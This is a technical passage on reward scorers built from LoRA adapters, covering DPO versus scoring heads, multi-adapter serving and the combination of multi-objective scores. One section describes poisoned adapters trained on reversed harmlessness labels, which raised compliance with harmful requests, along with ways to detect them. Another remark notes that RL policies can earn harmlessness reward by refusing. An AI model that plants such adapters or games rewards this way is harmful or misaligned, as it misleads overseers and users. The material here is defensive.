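| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scoring head | 69.97% | 49.16% |
| Tulu 3 8B, scoring head | 62.68% | 39.26% |
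| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 55.38% | 31.07% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, asked whether the response is good | 66.81% | 43.82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, asked to rank all four | 58.23% | 36.84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, asked for a mark out of ten | 43.77% | 20.02% |
| Qwen3 235B, asked to rank all four | 69.77% | 49.27% |

The Tulu model with a scoring head beat the related DPO model by 7.3 points on pairs and by 8.2 points on best-of-four selection, where the DPO model was only six points better than guessing. Zhou and Li report that the model with the scoring head also ranked more consistently across the three wordings.

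This comparison is less controlled than the two above. Zhou and Li used existing models with the same backbone instead of training a matched pair, so differences in training data or settings may account for part of the gap. Length may also contribute, because they summed the log-ratios without dividing by length. The most verbose style averaged about twice as many tokens as the tersest, so any general drift in probabilities would favour one end of that range. The result is still in the same direction as Lin and colleagues' findings on shifted data.

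### Adapters on both sides

None of these experiments settles whether to train an adapter with DPO or with a scoring head. Razin and colleagues trained every weight, and Lin and colleagues do not mention adapters. Zhou and Li tested existing models, as did Zang and colleagues in their audit. The Google study of LoRA reward models described earlier covers the scoring head but not the implicit reward.

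The results may not carry over to a typical DPO adapter, because Razin and colleagues' theory fixes the internal states and trains the output vectors, while the adapter changes the internal states and leaves the output layer frozen. In the earlier example, moving the internal state towards the vector for "yes" would also raise the match with "sure" if the two vectors are similar. "Sure" and "never" would then no longer be guaranteed to stay tied, so a DPO adapter might handle synonyms better than the theory predicts. But the same mechanism also produces likelihood displacement, in which an answer with the wrong meaning gains probability. Razin and colleagues' experiments let the internal states change too, and the gap persisted.

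A low rank may also hurt the implicit reward more than the scoring head, because the implicit reward depends on accurate probabilities at every token. This is a guess, but testing it takes little compute. The developer trains a DPO adapter and a scoring-head adapter on the same pairs, each at ranks 16 and 128. If the gap between DPO and the scoring head narrows at the higher rank, capacity is part of the problem. If the gap stays the same, the form of the score is the more likely cause. The developer should test each scorer on the held-out, reworded and new-domain pairs, with at least three random seeds.

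### Which scorer to choose

An adapter with a scoring head is the better default when the model will only be used for scoring. It matched or beat DPO in most of the tests, and its lead was most consistent on responses from models and datasets it did not train on, which make up most of what a deployed scorer has to score. It is also simpler to use, because it needs no reference model and no record of β. With extra labels, it can learn an absolute threshold, which an implicit reward does not provide.

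A DPO adapter makes sense when the same adapter will also generate text, since one training run produces both the generator and the scorer. It is also reasonable when a developer already has a DPO-trained model and its reference model and wants a rough score without further training. In either case, the developer should test the scorer on responses from the models it will judge, and retrain it with a scoring head if its accuracy falls sharply on those responses. For mathematics and code, the evidence is too mixed to recommend either a DPO adapter or a scoring head by default, so it is worth training both.

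Prompting a language model to judge responses needs no preference pairs, so it is the obvious choice when an objective is new or its definition is likely to change. The results depend heavily on how the question is asked. In Zhou and Li's tests, Qwen2.5 7B did best when they asked whether a response was good and used the log-probability of "yes" as the score. When they asked for a mark out of ten, it did worse on pairs than random guessing, partly because whole-number marks often tie and a tie counts as an error.

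Prompted judges are weak on consistency. With the yes-or-no question, Qwen2.5 7B gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt only 34.58% of the time, compared with 57.95% for the best scoring head of similar size. When it was asked to rank all four responses, its rankings agreed only 1.64% of the time, and even the 235-billion-parameter judge's agreed only 16.34% of the time. Zhou and Li shuffled the responses before each ranking, so some of this inconsistency may come from the order of the responses rather than the wording of the prompt. A developer can average the judge's verdicts over several orders and wordings, but this takes more computation per response.

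Developers can also train a judge. Razin and colleagues trained their six models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a response was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. After training on UltraFeedback, these judges reached 71.4% on held-out pairs, 66.6% on reworded or translated ones and 61.6% on new domains. They were a few points behind the scoring head on the held-out pairs and close to it on the other two sets. A developer can therefore start with a prompted judge, collect preference pairs while using it, train an adapter with a scoring head once there are enough pairs, and keep the judge to check cases where the two disagree.

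## Serving and swapping many adapters on one base model

With either DPO or a scoring head, five objectives mean five adapters that share one base model. The adapter files take up very little storage, but each adapter has to process every response separately, which adds compute. If the server attaches an adapter to the wrong model, the adapter gives wrong scores without any warning.

### Merged or separate

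A server can apply an adapter in two mathematically equivalent ways:

$$\Big(W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA\Big)x\;=\;Wx+\frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$$

On the left, the server merges the adapter into the weights in advance. On the right, it keeps the adapter separate and adds its contribution for each input x.

Merging avoids the small extra computation of a separate adapter, but it makes switching objectives slower. To switch, the server has to subtract one adapter from every adapted layer and add the next, and it can score only one objective at a time. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches on a 7-billion-parameter model in *S-LoRA*. Merging was faster with one adapter, but its performance declined with more than two, mainly because switching left the GPU underused.

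Rounding is another reason to keep a scorer's adapter separate from the base model. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so merging an update of 0.00005 leaves the weight unchanged. Subtracting a merged adapter later does not always restore the original weight. These errors may not matter for text generation, but a DPO score consists entirely of small differences from the original model. A DPO scorer also needs the unmodified base model as its reference, so scoring even one objective involves switching between two models.

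### How a server mixes adapters in one batch

When a model generates text, each step produces one token per request, and the GPU spends much of its time reading weights from memory. Requests in the same batch can share those reads. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) found that increasing the batch from 1 request to 32 raised the time per step only from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short sequences. But requests can share a batch only if they use the same weights, and merging adapters into the base model creates a different set of weights for each adapter.

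Keeping adapters separate from the base weights lets a server handle requests for several adapters in one batch. For a batch of 32 requests across five adapters, the server computes Wx for all 32 in one multiplication. It then groups the requests by adapter, computes B(Ax) for each group and adds the results to the matching outputs. Requests for the base model need only Wx.

Punica introduced a GPU routine for the grouped step. With rank-16 adapters on Llama 2 7B, it generated 1,044 tokens per second on one GPU, and throughput stayed high however the requests were spread over adapters. Chen and colleagues report 12 times the throughput of earlier systems, with 2 milliseconds of added latency per token. Those earlier systems could not mix adapters in a batch and often processed only one to three requests at a time. In the test where all requests used the same adapter, vLLM, a widely used open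 serving system, was slightly faster at 1,140 tokens per second, but it ran without the adapter. Punica took about 2 milliseconds to load a new adapter from main memory to the GPU.

S-LoRA extended the idea to thousands of adapters. It keeps them all in main memory and copies to the GPU only those used in the current batch. There, the adapters share one pool of memory with the requests' intermediate results. The table shows requests completed per second on one 80 GB A100 GPU, with rank-8 adapters on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

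| Adapters | S-LoRA | vLLM with merged copies | Hugging Face PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory | Not tested |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |

Throughput hardly falls because the batch size limits how many adapters are active at once, however many are stored. The vLLM column is only of historical interest because vLLM did not support LoRA at the time and had to run a full merged copy of the model for each adapter.

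vLLM now supports separate adapters on one base model. According to its documentation page *LoRA Adapters*, each request names an adapter as if it were a model, and the server processes that request alongside requests for other adapters and for the base model. The operator sets how many adapters a batch may contain and the highest rank the server accepts. Setting that rank much higher than necessary wastes memory and can slow the server down.

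The number of active adapters still affects speed. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured vLLM with 256 requests per batch. Going from 8 to 128 different adapters raised the median time per step from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds on Llama 3.2 3B, and from 35.7 to 80.0 on Mistral 7B. Much of the extra time is wasted because vLLM reserves enough GPU work for the whole batch for every adapter, so an adapter with 10 requests gets 16 blocks of work when it needs one. With 128 adapters, matching the reservation to the adapter with the most requests cut the time spent on adapters by about 28%.

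Other recent systems attack the same overhead in different ways:

- *LoRAForge* (2026) compresses the adapters after training. With 85 adapters on two base models, this raised throughput by a factor of 1.92 on one type of GPU and cut the slowest 1% of token times from at least 222 milliseconds to about 41. It also eliminated roughly 840 adapter loads per run.
- *InfiniLoRA* (2026) moves the adapter calculations to a separate server and reports a request rate 3.05 times higher within its latency targets.
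- *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) proposes dividing a GPU's processors between the base model and the adapters so that both run at the same time.

A developer with five objectives is unlikely to need any of these, because five adapters fit easily in GPU memory. Some of the speed-ups would also change the scores. LoRazor, for example, switches an adapter off partway through a response, which raises throughput by up to three times but lowers task accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points. In a DPO scorer, the tokens after the switch would contribute almost nothing to the score. Compressing an adapter changes its weights, so the developer should repeat the accuracy tests afterwards.

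### Why cheap storage does not mean cheap scoring

All these throughput figures come from generating text, not scoring it. A scorer processes all the tokens of a finished response in one pass, just as a generator processes its prompt. Chen and colleagues found that prompt processing already uses the GPU's full computing capacity, so the time grows in proportion to the number of requests. Batching still keeps the GPU busy, but it cannot complete five scoring passes in little more time than one.

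With n DPO adapters on one base model, scoring a response takes n + 1 passes, one with each adapter and one without any. The passes can run in the same batch as separate requests, but they cannot share much work. As a model reads a text, it stores intermediate results called keys and values for every token and layer, which it reuses when processing later tokens. An adapter changes the output of the first layer it modifies, and therefore the input to every later layer, so the keys and values computed with the helpfulness adapter are wrong for the harmlessness adapter.

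A reward model with several outputs avoids the repetition. ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, scores 19 objectives. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, describes ArmoRM's scoring head as a matrix with one row per objective. Each row turns the same internal state of 4,096 numbers into a score. The head has only about 78,000 weights, so computing 19 scores takes practically the same amount of compute as computing one.

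Suppose a developer wants to score 1,000 responses for five objectives. Each prompt has 200 tokens and each response has 300, so one pass over the full set covers 500,000 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations per token, or 8 × 10¹⁵ for the pass. The times below assume a GPU that sustains 150 trillion operations per second, about half the peak rate of an A100.

| Scorer | Passes per response | Total passes | Tokens processed | Time |
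|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five DPO adapters and the reference | 6 | 6,000 | 3.0 million | 5 min 21 s |
| Five adapters with a scoring head each | 5 | 5,000 | 2.5 million | 4 min 28 s |
| One model with five outputs | 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 million | 54 s |

Five rank-8 adapters add only about 1.3% to the base model's storage, but scoring with them takes six times as long as with the multi-output model. For a one-off job of 1,000 responses, the difference of four and a half minutes hardly matters. Scoring a million responses takes 89 GPU-hours with the adapters and 15 with the multi-output model.

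Saving the reference log-probabilities takes little storage, since there is one number per response, and adding a sixth objective later then requires 1,000 new passes instead of 2,000. If the responses come in groups of ten per prompt, each adapter can process a prompt once and reuse its keys and values for all ten. This cuts the tokens per adapter from 500,000 to 320,000, although a multi-output model can save the same share of its tokens.

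Scoring in stages saves more. The developer can run the harmlessness adapter first, discard the lower-scoring half of the responses to each prompt, and run the other four adapters on the rest. Including the reference passes, this takes 4,000 passes instead of 6,000. This method works only if a response with a poor harmlessness score would lose regardless of its other scores.

The developer could also adapt only the last 16 of the model's 32 layers. All the adapters can then share the first half of each pass, which reduces the computation from 6 full passes to the equivalent of 3.5. Adapting fewer layers may lower accuracy, so the developer would have to compare this with adapters on all 32 layers.

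The drawback of a multi-output model is that all the objectives depend on the same internal states. If the developer retrains the model to improve its harmlessness scores, the helpfulness scores will also change. With separate adapters, the developer can replace the harmlessness scorer without changing the other four. The developer can add an output to a multi-output model without retraining the rest, but the new output can use only information that the internal states already contain.

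Separate adapters are most useful while the objectives are still changing, or when each request needs only one or two of them. Once the objectives are settled and every response needs every score, a single adapter with several outputs is usually the better choice because it needs less compute, provided its rankings are still accurate enough.

### Training several adapters side by side

Adapters can also share a base model during training. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system with an experimental option for this. The trainer holds one frozen base model and several adapters, each with its own dataset, reward, optimiser state and step count. A batch can mix examples for different adapters. After each step, the trainer sends only the changed adapters to the servers that generate text.

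Because the base model is frozen, an example for one objective produces gradients only for that objective's adapter. Apart from rounding and the order of the examples, each adapter should turn out as it would if trained alone. Training the adapters together mainly saves memory. On an 8-billion-parameter model, five separate runs with rank-8 adapters would hold about 82 GB of weights and optimiser data in total, while a combined run would hold about 18 GB. Both figures exclude activations, which depend on the batch.

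Computation stays about the same, since each pair still needs its own passes with its own adapter. With DPO, though, if two objectives have labels on the same responses, as in BeaverTails, the developer can compute the reference log-probabilities once and use them for both.

Miles is primarily a system for reinforcement learning. Its built-in losses are policy, value and supervised, so DPO would probably need a custom loss, which Miles lets users supply. LoRA works with only one of its two training backends, and the multi-adapter option requires separate GPUs for training and generation.

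Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, trained five adapters jointly rather than independently on one base model, aiming for at least one to solve each problem. On Sudoku puzzles, the five together solved 80.3%, compared with 74.2% for five attempts by a single adapter. A single adapter with five times the rank did no better than 74.2%. The five adapters had specialised, and 44.0% of the puzzles were solved by exactly one of them.

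That result relied on a shared reward, which made each adapter's training depend on the others' outputs. Each scorer should instead learn only from labels for its own objective, such as helpfulness, so each adapter needs its own loss even if they all train in the same run.

### Keeping an adapter with its model

An adapter's scores are valid only with the base model, reference model, β and prompt format used in its training. A server enforces few of these. It cannot detect a wrong β, for example, because it returns log-probabilities, and separate code subtracts the reference values and multiplies by β. The vLLM documentation describes a field for the name of an adapter's base model, but the field is optional and mainly for display. An adapter may therefore load without an error on a different version of its base model with layers of the same size, and produce plausible but wrong scores.

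Some server settings can also change scores without warning. One vLLM option limits adapters to certain layers to improve speed. If the operator limits adapters to the attention output layers, an adapter trained on all linear layers loses most of its changes to the model. For some models that divide their layers into specialised parts called experts, the operator may also have to declare how the adapter file arranges its weights. According to vLLM, a wrong declaration produces garbage without an error at load time.

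Replacing an adapter under its existing name is another risk. vLLM allows this because reinforcement learning updates adapters constantly. If a developer does it with a scorer, scores from before and after the change will have the same label in the database. It is safer to give every adapter a permanent version name and store that name with each score, along with a checksum of the adapter file. When Miles uses dedicated servers to evaluate a model during training, it similarly confirms that every server has loaded the expected version and that no request used a mixture of versions.

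Saved reference log-probabilities need the same treatment, because they also depend on the base model and the prompt format. They should also come from the same software as the adapter's log-probabilities. RadixArk points out that two programs with identical weights give slightly different probabilities because they do the arithmetic differently, and that the differences accumulate over long sequences. If one program's log-probabilities are consistently higher, mixing the two makes the scores depend spuriously on length.

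Miles can make its two programs give identical results, but only for two small Qwen3 models and at reduced speed. For a scorer, a simpler solution is to run both passes on the same server with the same settings.

When the developer upgrades the base model, every adapter needs retraining and every saved reference value needs replacing. A multi-output reward model would also need retraining, but it is one model instead of five. Old and new scores are not comparable, even for the same response. The developer should therefore keep the old base model and its adapters running until the new set has passed the same accuracy tests. Any stored responses that still matter should be rescored.

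### Mislabelled and harmful adapters

An adapter file's size and format don't show what the adapter rewards. If someone accidentally swaps the chosen and rejected responses in the harmlessness data, the resulting adapter loads normally but scores harmful answers higher than harmless ones. Someone could also supply such an adapter on purpose. vLLM can load adapters while it is running, including from public repositories, but its documentation warns against using this feature in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. A developer should load adapters only from a store with restricted write access and verify the checksum each time.

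Researchers have begun to study whether an adapter's training objective can be identified from its weights. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, examined 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, all of rank 8 on the query and value layers. Ten were trained by supervised fine-tuning on good responses, eight by DPO on reversed harmlessness labels, and six by DPO on reversed helpfulness labels. Another ten were made without training, by writing a chosen change directly into the weights, and four were left over from an earlier experiment.

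Paul described each adapter by the size, shape and direction of its changes in every layer and trained a simple classifier on these features. In all six comparisons between adapter types, the classifier ranked every test adapter of one type above every test adapter of the other. But each type had only two to five test adapters. The hardest comparison, between the two kinds of DPO adapter, had five in total. If three were of one kind and two of the other, random scores would separate them perfectly one time in ten.

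Another of Paul's analyses gives better support. Without using the labels, it found the direction in which the DPO adapters' weights varied most, and that direction separated the two objectives perfectly. But the DPO runs all used the same random seed and 200 training examples, and runs for the same objective differed mainly in length. Adapters for the same objective may therefore be similar because they learned from the same examples rather than because they share an objective.

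The study's main groups also contain no DPO adapters trained on correct labels, the case that matters most for a scorer, so the classifier may have learned to tell DPO from supervised fine-tuning rather than bad adapters from good ones. Reversed labels are likely to be hard to detect because reversing every label flips the sign of the first update to B and leaves A unchanged, so the product BA has the same size and shape but the opposite sign. Paul's direction features use singular vectors, whose sign is arbitrary, so early in training they could not reliably distinguish an adapter trained on correct labels from one trained on reversed labels either.

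The classifier, trained on supervised and DPO adapters, failed completely on adapters with directly written changes, rating every one of them healthier than every DPO adapter. None of the directly written adapters could produce coherent text, so, as Paul acknowledges, the failure may be better evidence about those broken adapters than about other training methods.

The link to behaviour was clearer. The adapters with reversed harmlessness labels complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the supervised adapters. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's output had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance, although this mostly reflects the gap between supervised and DPO adapters.

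For now, weight statistics are at most an extra warning sign. A developer can detect reversed labels much more directly by scoring trusted preference pairs with the adapter. If the labels were reversed, an adapter that should reach 75% accuracy would reach only about 25%, and with 50 pairs the standard error is only about 6 points. This test can still miss a deliberate fault that appears only on unusual inputs, so the developer also needs to know who trained the adapter and on what data.

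## Combining the scores of several objectives

A developer with separate scorers for helpfulness and harmlessness has to combine their scores to pick one response or train one policy, usually with a weighted sum. Equal weights give the two scorers equal influence only if their scores vary by similar amounts, and implicit rewards from different adapters often don't.

### Putting the scores on one scale

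Suppose two adapters score two responses to the same prompt, and the helpfulness scores typically vary five times as much as the harmlessness scores.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Raw sum | Standardised sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.00 |
| Response 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.25 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 0.4 | | |

The raw sum prefers response 1. Dividing each score by its standard deviation gives 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 for response 1 and 0.25 + 1.0 = 1.25 for response 2, so the standardised sum prefers response 2. Compared with the standardised sum, the raw sum gave helpfulness five times the weight of harmlessness. (Subtracting the average score first would change both sums equally, so it makes no difference to the choice.)

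A difference in spread like this can come entirely from the training settings. With perfect training, β would not affect the spread, because the log-ratios would adjust to fit the labels. But training stops after a set number of steps, and the same change in log-probability produces a score five times as large at β = 0.5 as at β = 0.1. Longer training also widens the margins, so an adapter trained for three epochs can outweigh one trained for a single epoch.

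The developer should measure how much scores vary among responses to the same prompt, because the level of an implicit reward changes from one prompt to the next. The developer can do this by sampling several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, subtracting each prompt's average score, and taking the standard deviation of all the differences. The developer should save the result with β in the adapter's folder.

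Standardising each prompt's responses separately is riskier. Four responses with harmlessness scores of 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43 get the same standardised scores as four with −3, −1, 1 and 3. If all the responses to a prompt are equally safe, noise in the harmlessness scores counts as much as a real difference would.

In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) tested this kind of standardisation in reinforcement learning, with groups of eight responses per prompt. It improved the trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness on all four models tested. On mathematics problems with formatting instructions, it helped two models and hurt two. On rewriting comments to hide personal details, it hurt both models tested. The mathematics rewards already lay between 0 and 1, and Karouzos and Aletras suggest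 that standardising gave too much weight to whichever reward hardly varied within a group.

The developer can also calibrate each scorer by fitting one multiplier c so that σ(c × margin) matches the preferences in held-out labels. A calibrated margin of 1 then means a 73% preference for every objective. But calibrated margins are smaller for objectives where labellers disagree more, so those objectives lose influence in the sum. Since both methods affect how much each objective counts, the developer should choose the scaling and the weights together.

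### Where the objectives can meet

A developer can combine objectives at four points, which differ mainly in what it costs to change the weights later.

| Where | What the developer trains | To change the weights | Cost of a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | One scorer per objective | Recalculate the sum | Several candidates, each scored on every objective |
| Training | One policy per set of weights | Train again | One ordinary response |
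| Adapter parameters | One adapter per objective | Average again | One ordinary response |
| Generation | One scorer per objective | Change the exponents | A pass through every scorer for each token |

The simplest way to combine objectives is to sum the scores of finished candidates, which lets the developer test many weightings on stored scores. However, this method can only choose among the candidates the policy writes. To compare best-of-N sampling with trained policies, Zhou and colleagues tried to match their distances from the reference model. For policies trained with β = 0.5, 64 candidates were enough, but β = 0.1 required an impractically large number, so they stopped at 128.

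### Combining objectives in training

The method that Zhou and colleagues propose, multi-objective DPO (MODPO), trains a policy on the labels for one objective and uses a scorer to account for the others. Let λ be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − λ the weight on harmlessness. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the policy's implicit reward should then equal λ times the helpfulness reward plus 1 − λ times the harmlessness reward. Subtracting the harmlessness part and dividing by λ leaves the helpfulness reward, which is what the helpfulness labels describe. For a pair with helpfulness labels, the loss is

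$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{m-(1-\lambda)\,m_{\text{harm}}}{\lambda}\right)$$

where m is the policy's margin and m_harm is the margin that the harmlessness scorer gives the same pair. The paper calls the subtracted part the margin term. With λ = 1 it disappears, leaving ordinary DPO.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and labellers find response A more helpful than response B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a helpfulness difference of 1. The harmlessness scorer puts A 2 points below B. The weighted sum of the differences is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. The expression inside σ is (m + 1)/0.5, which must equal the helpfulness difference of 1, so m is −0.5. The policy therefore learns to score B higher, although most of the labels favour A.

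In the BeaverTails experiment, the harmlessness scorer was a LoRA adapter trained with DPO, and its implicit reward supplied the margin term. A developer can therefore use an existing harmlessness adapter directly in MODPO after checking its scale. The same adapter serves as the policy for λ = 0, where the formula would divide by zero. Zhou and colleagues also tried a scoring head as the harmlessness scorer, and none of the set-ups they compared was clearly better.

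They trained policies at six values of λ on about 8,000 pairs, first with labels from two public reward models that also graded the results. MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as those of RLHF on a weighted sum of rewards. MODPO was generally better on helpfulness and RLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a policy trained with reinforcement learning can easily earn a harmlessness reward by refusing. MODPO also consistently beat the simpler methods of averaging separately trained DPO models and running DPO on both sets of labels with weighted losses. With the original human labels and GPT models as judges, MODPO produced better trade-offs than RLHF.

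The paper claims a threefold saving in computation. Training one policy took 4.0 GPU-hours with MODPO and 13.8 with RLHF. On a second task, answering questions from a given text, it took 9.4 and 34.0. These figures exclude the time to train the scorers. If the harmlessness adapter takes another 4 hours, a single policy takes about 8 hours with MODPO, against 13.8 plus the time to train two reward models with RLHF. For all six weightings, the total is about 24 hours against 83 plus the reward models, so the claim holds for developers who need many policies. However, the paper compares MODPO's computation only with that of reinforcement learning. Averaging needs just two DPO runs for any number of weightings.

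### Why weighted losses differ from weighted scores

Weighting the DPO losses can rank responses differently from MODPO, though it seems simpler. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, and response A leads B by 3 on helpfulness but trails by 5 on harmlessness. Under MODPO, the weighted sum of the scores is 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2, which favours B. The weighted loss fits the weighted average of the two preference probabilities, 0.6 × 95.3% + 0.4 × 0.7% = 57.4%, which favours A. Probabilities level off near 0% and 100%, so a very large difference in harmlessness affects the average little more than a moderate one.

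Training on several losses can also produce conflicting gradients. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, point out that a weighted sum of the gradients can miss a direction that would improve every objective. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients of its helpfulness and harmlessness losses are (10, 0) and (−1, 1). Their average is (4.5, 0.5). A small step against this average lowers the helpfulness loss but raises the harmlessness loss, while a small step against (1, 2) lowers both.

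Their method, RACO, starts from the weighted gradient and searches nearby for the update that most helps the objective that would otherwise gain least. It then caps each objective's share of the correction at the user's weight for that objective, because an uncapped correction can favour an objective the user cares little about. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarisation and safety tasks with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. They also prove that any point where training settles is a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss. RACO therefore changes training's route and may lead to a better stopping point, but it doesn't remove the difference between weighted losses and weighted scores.

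Chen and colleagues also criticise MODPO for needing a separate reward model for each set of weights. MODPO uses the same harmlessness scorer for every set of weights, so the criticism is correct only if the trained policies count as reward models.

### Averaging the adapters

If each objective has its own adapter on the same base model, the developer can add a weighted average of the changes to each layer:

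$$W(\lambda)=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_i\lambda_iB_iA_i$$

The average has to be over the products BA, because averaging the A and B matrices separately and then multiplying them also produces terms such as B₁A₂, which neither adapter learned. Placing the B matrices side by side and stacking the weighted A matrices gives the average of the products, and can combine two rank-8 adapters into one rank-16 adapter. If the adapters are weighted equally, the one with the larger weight changes dominates the average.

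An averaged adapter might also work as a combined scorer, which would let the developer score five objectives in two passes instead of six. Log-probabilities change almost linearly for small changes to the parameters, so the averaged adapter's log-ratio should be close to the weighted sum of the separate log-ratios. The published comparisons of averaging are based on generated text, so the developer should first check the averaged adapter's rankings against those of the separate scores.

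Adapters trained separately may also work poorly together, because neither has learned from responses that the mixture generates. Karouzos and Aletras therefore train them jointly in a method called LambdaMix. Each update uses the same weighting to mix the adapters when generating responses and to combine the rewards for those responses. When they varied the mixture during training but kept the reward weights equal, changing the mixture after training moved average helpfulness by only 0.12 points, compared with 1.93 for the full method. However, each adapter learns from all the rewards, so none of them is a scorer for a single objective.

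### Guiding each token

The fourth option leaves the base model unchanged and adjusts its next-token probabilities as it writes. In *GenARM* (2024), each scorer is an autoregressive reward model, which *PARM* (2025) defines as a language model whose summed log-probabilities are the reward. With one such model π_i for each objective, the system samples each token from

$$\tilde\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\prod_i\pi_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\lambda_i/\beta}$$

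This reward has no reference model. With DPO adapters, the developer would use the ratio π_i/π_ref in place of π_i. If every β is the same, the base model is the reference, and the weights add up to 1, then the reference probabilities cancel and only the product of π_i^λ_i remains. Multi-objective decoding (MOD), an earlier method, uses this product to combine the predictions of separately trained policies.

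Suppose the next token is either "Sure" or "Sorry". The helpfulness adapter gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9, and the harmlessness adapter gives it 0.2. With equal weights, "Sure" gets √(0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.42 and "Sorry" gets √(0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.28, which become 60% and 40% after rescaling. With weights of 0.7 on harmlessness and 0.3 on helpfulness, "Sure" falls to 42%.

This method only approximates the best policy for the combined reward, because rescaling at every token ignores how good the possible continuations are under the combined objective. The method is also slow. When Xie and colleagues guided a 13-billion-parameter model with 7-billion-parameter scorers for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, generating 128 tokens took 18.6 seconds with three separate scorers and 8.7 seconds with a single scorer that takes the objectives' weights as an input. PARM introduced that kind of scorer, and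 Xie and colleagues call their version UniARM. However, the developer has to retrain a single scorer to add an objective.

### Head-to-head results

Most comparisons test each method at several weightings and report the hypervolume, the area that the resulting pairs of scores cover above a fixed reference point. With the reference at (0, 0), a policy that scores (0.8, 0.5) covers 0.40. A second policy that scores (0.5, 0.8) adds 0.15, for a total of 0.55. Hypervolume depends on the reference point and the units of the scores, so it can be compared only within a study.

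Xie and colleagues tested five methods on helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B, using eleven weightings of the two objectives. They also report the mean inner product, which is the weighted sum of the two rewards averaged over the weightings.

| Method | How it combines objectives | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | Averages the policies' parameters | 68.54 | 1.61 |
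| MOD | Combines the policies' predictions | 88.73 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | Separate scorers guide the base model | 97.68 | 1.78 |
| PARM | One scorer guides the base model | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | One scorer guides the base model | 129.16 | 3.58 |

The first two rows matter most to a developer who already has DPO adapters, because both methods used one such adapter per objective. Combining the adapters' predictions worked considerably better than averaging their parameters, but it requires a pass through each adapter for every token. GenARM covers a larger area than MOD but has a lower mean inner product, so its best results matched the weights that produced them less closely.

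UniARM's lead comes partly from its training data, which included extra labels based on the weighted sum of both rewards. Without these labels, its hypervolume fell to 123.53, still higher than PARM's. The reward models that produced the training labels also scored the results, so the scores may overstate the improvement a person would notice. When the same 7-billion-parameter scorers guided a 65-billion-parameter model, UniARM's lead over PARM shrank, with hypervolumes of 131.81 and 120.85 respectively.

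Karouzos and Aletras compared more ways of merging adapters, on newer models. The table gives their hypervolumes for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.367 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.697 |
| Plain averaging | 0.624 | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.748 |
| TIES | 0.581 | 0.743 | 0.738 | 0.747 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.635 | 0.765 | 0.760 | 0.761 |
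| Preference Vector | 0.488 | 0.643 | 0.684 | 0.714 |
| HoE | 0.784 | 0.758 | 0.760 | 0.766 |
| LambdaMix | 0.763 | 0.791 | 0.874 | 0.855 |

TIES drops small changes and resolves conflicting signs before merging, but on the Qwen models it was not meaningfully better than plain averaging. Task arithmetic adds the adapters with weights that need not total 1, and it beat plain averaging on every model, probably because it can apply both adapters at full strength, whereas an equal average halves each one. It also offered 25 settings to choose from, compared with 11 for plain averaging.

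Preference Vector is the only method in the table built from DPO adapters, and on Qwen3.5-9B it did no better than the base model. This is weak evidence against DPO, because the other adapters were trained directly on reward models that appear to have also graded the results. The table also has no error bars, so differences of 0.01 may be due to chance.

*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces HoE, which extracts adapters from existing single-objective models, merges some of them for intermediate weightings of the objectives, and trains small routers to choose the mixture in each layer. Compressing the adapters below rank 128 noticeably hurt performance on mathematics. On the five HelpSteer attributes with equal weights, HoE averaged 62.1, compared with 60.0 for MOD and 58.2 for parameter averaging.

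Even when the user weights the objectives unequally, their table reports the plain average of the five scores, which ignores those weights. With weights of 0.33 on complexity and verbosity and 0.11 on each of the others, the plain averages are 62.1 for HoE, 60.5 for MOD and 58.9 for averaged parameters. The weighted averages are 54.5, 53.3 and 51.1. Both rank the methods in the same order here, but the rankings could differ in other cases.

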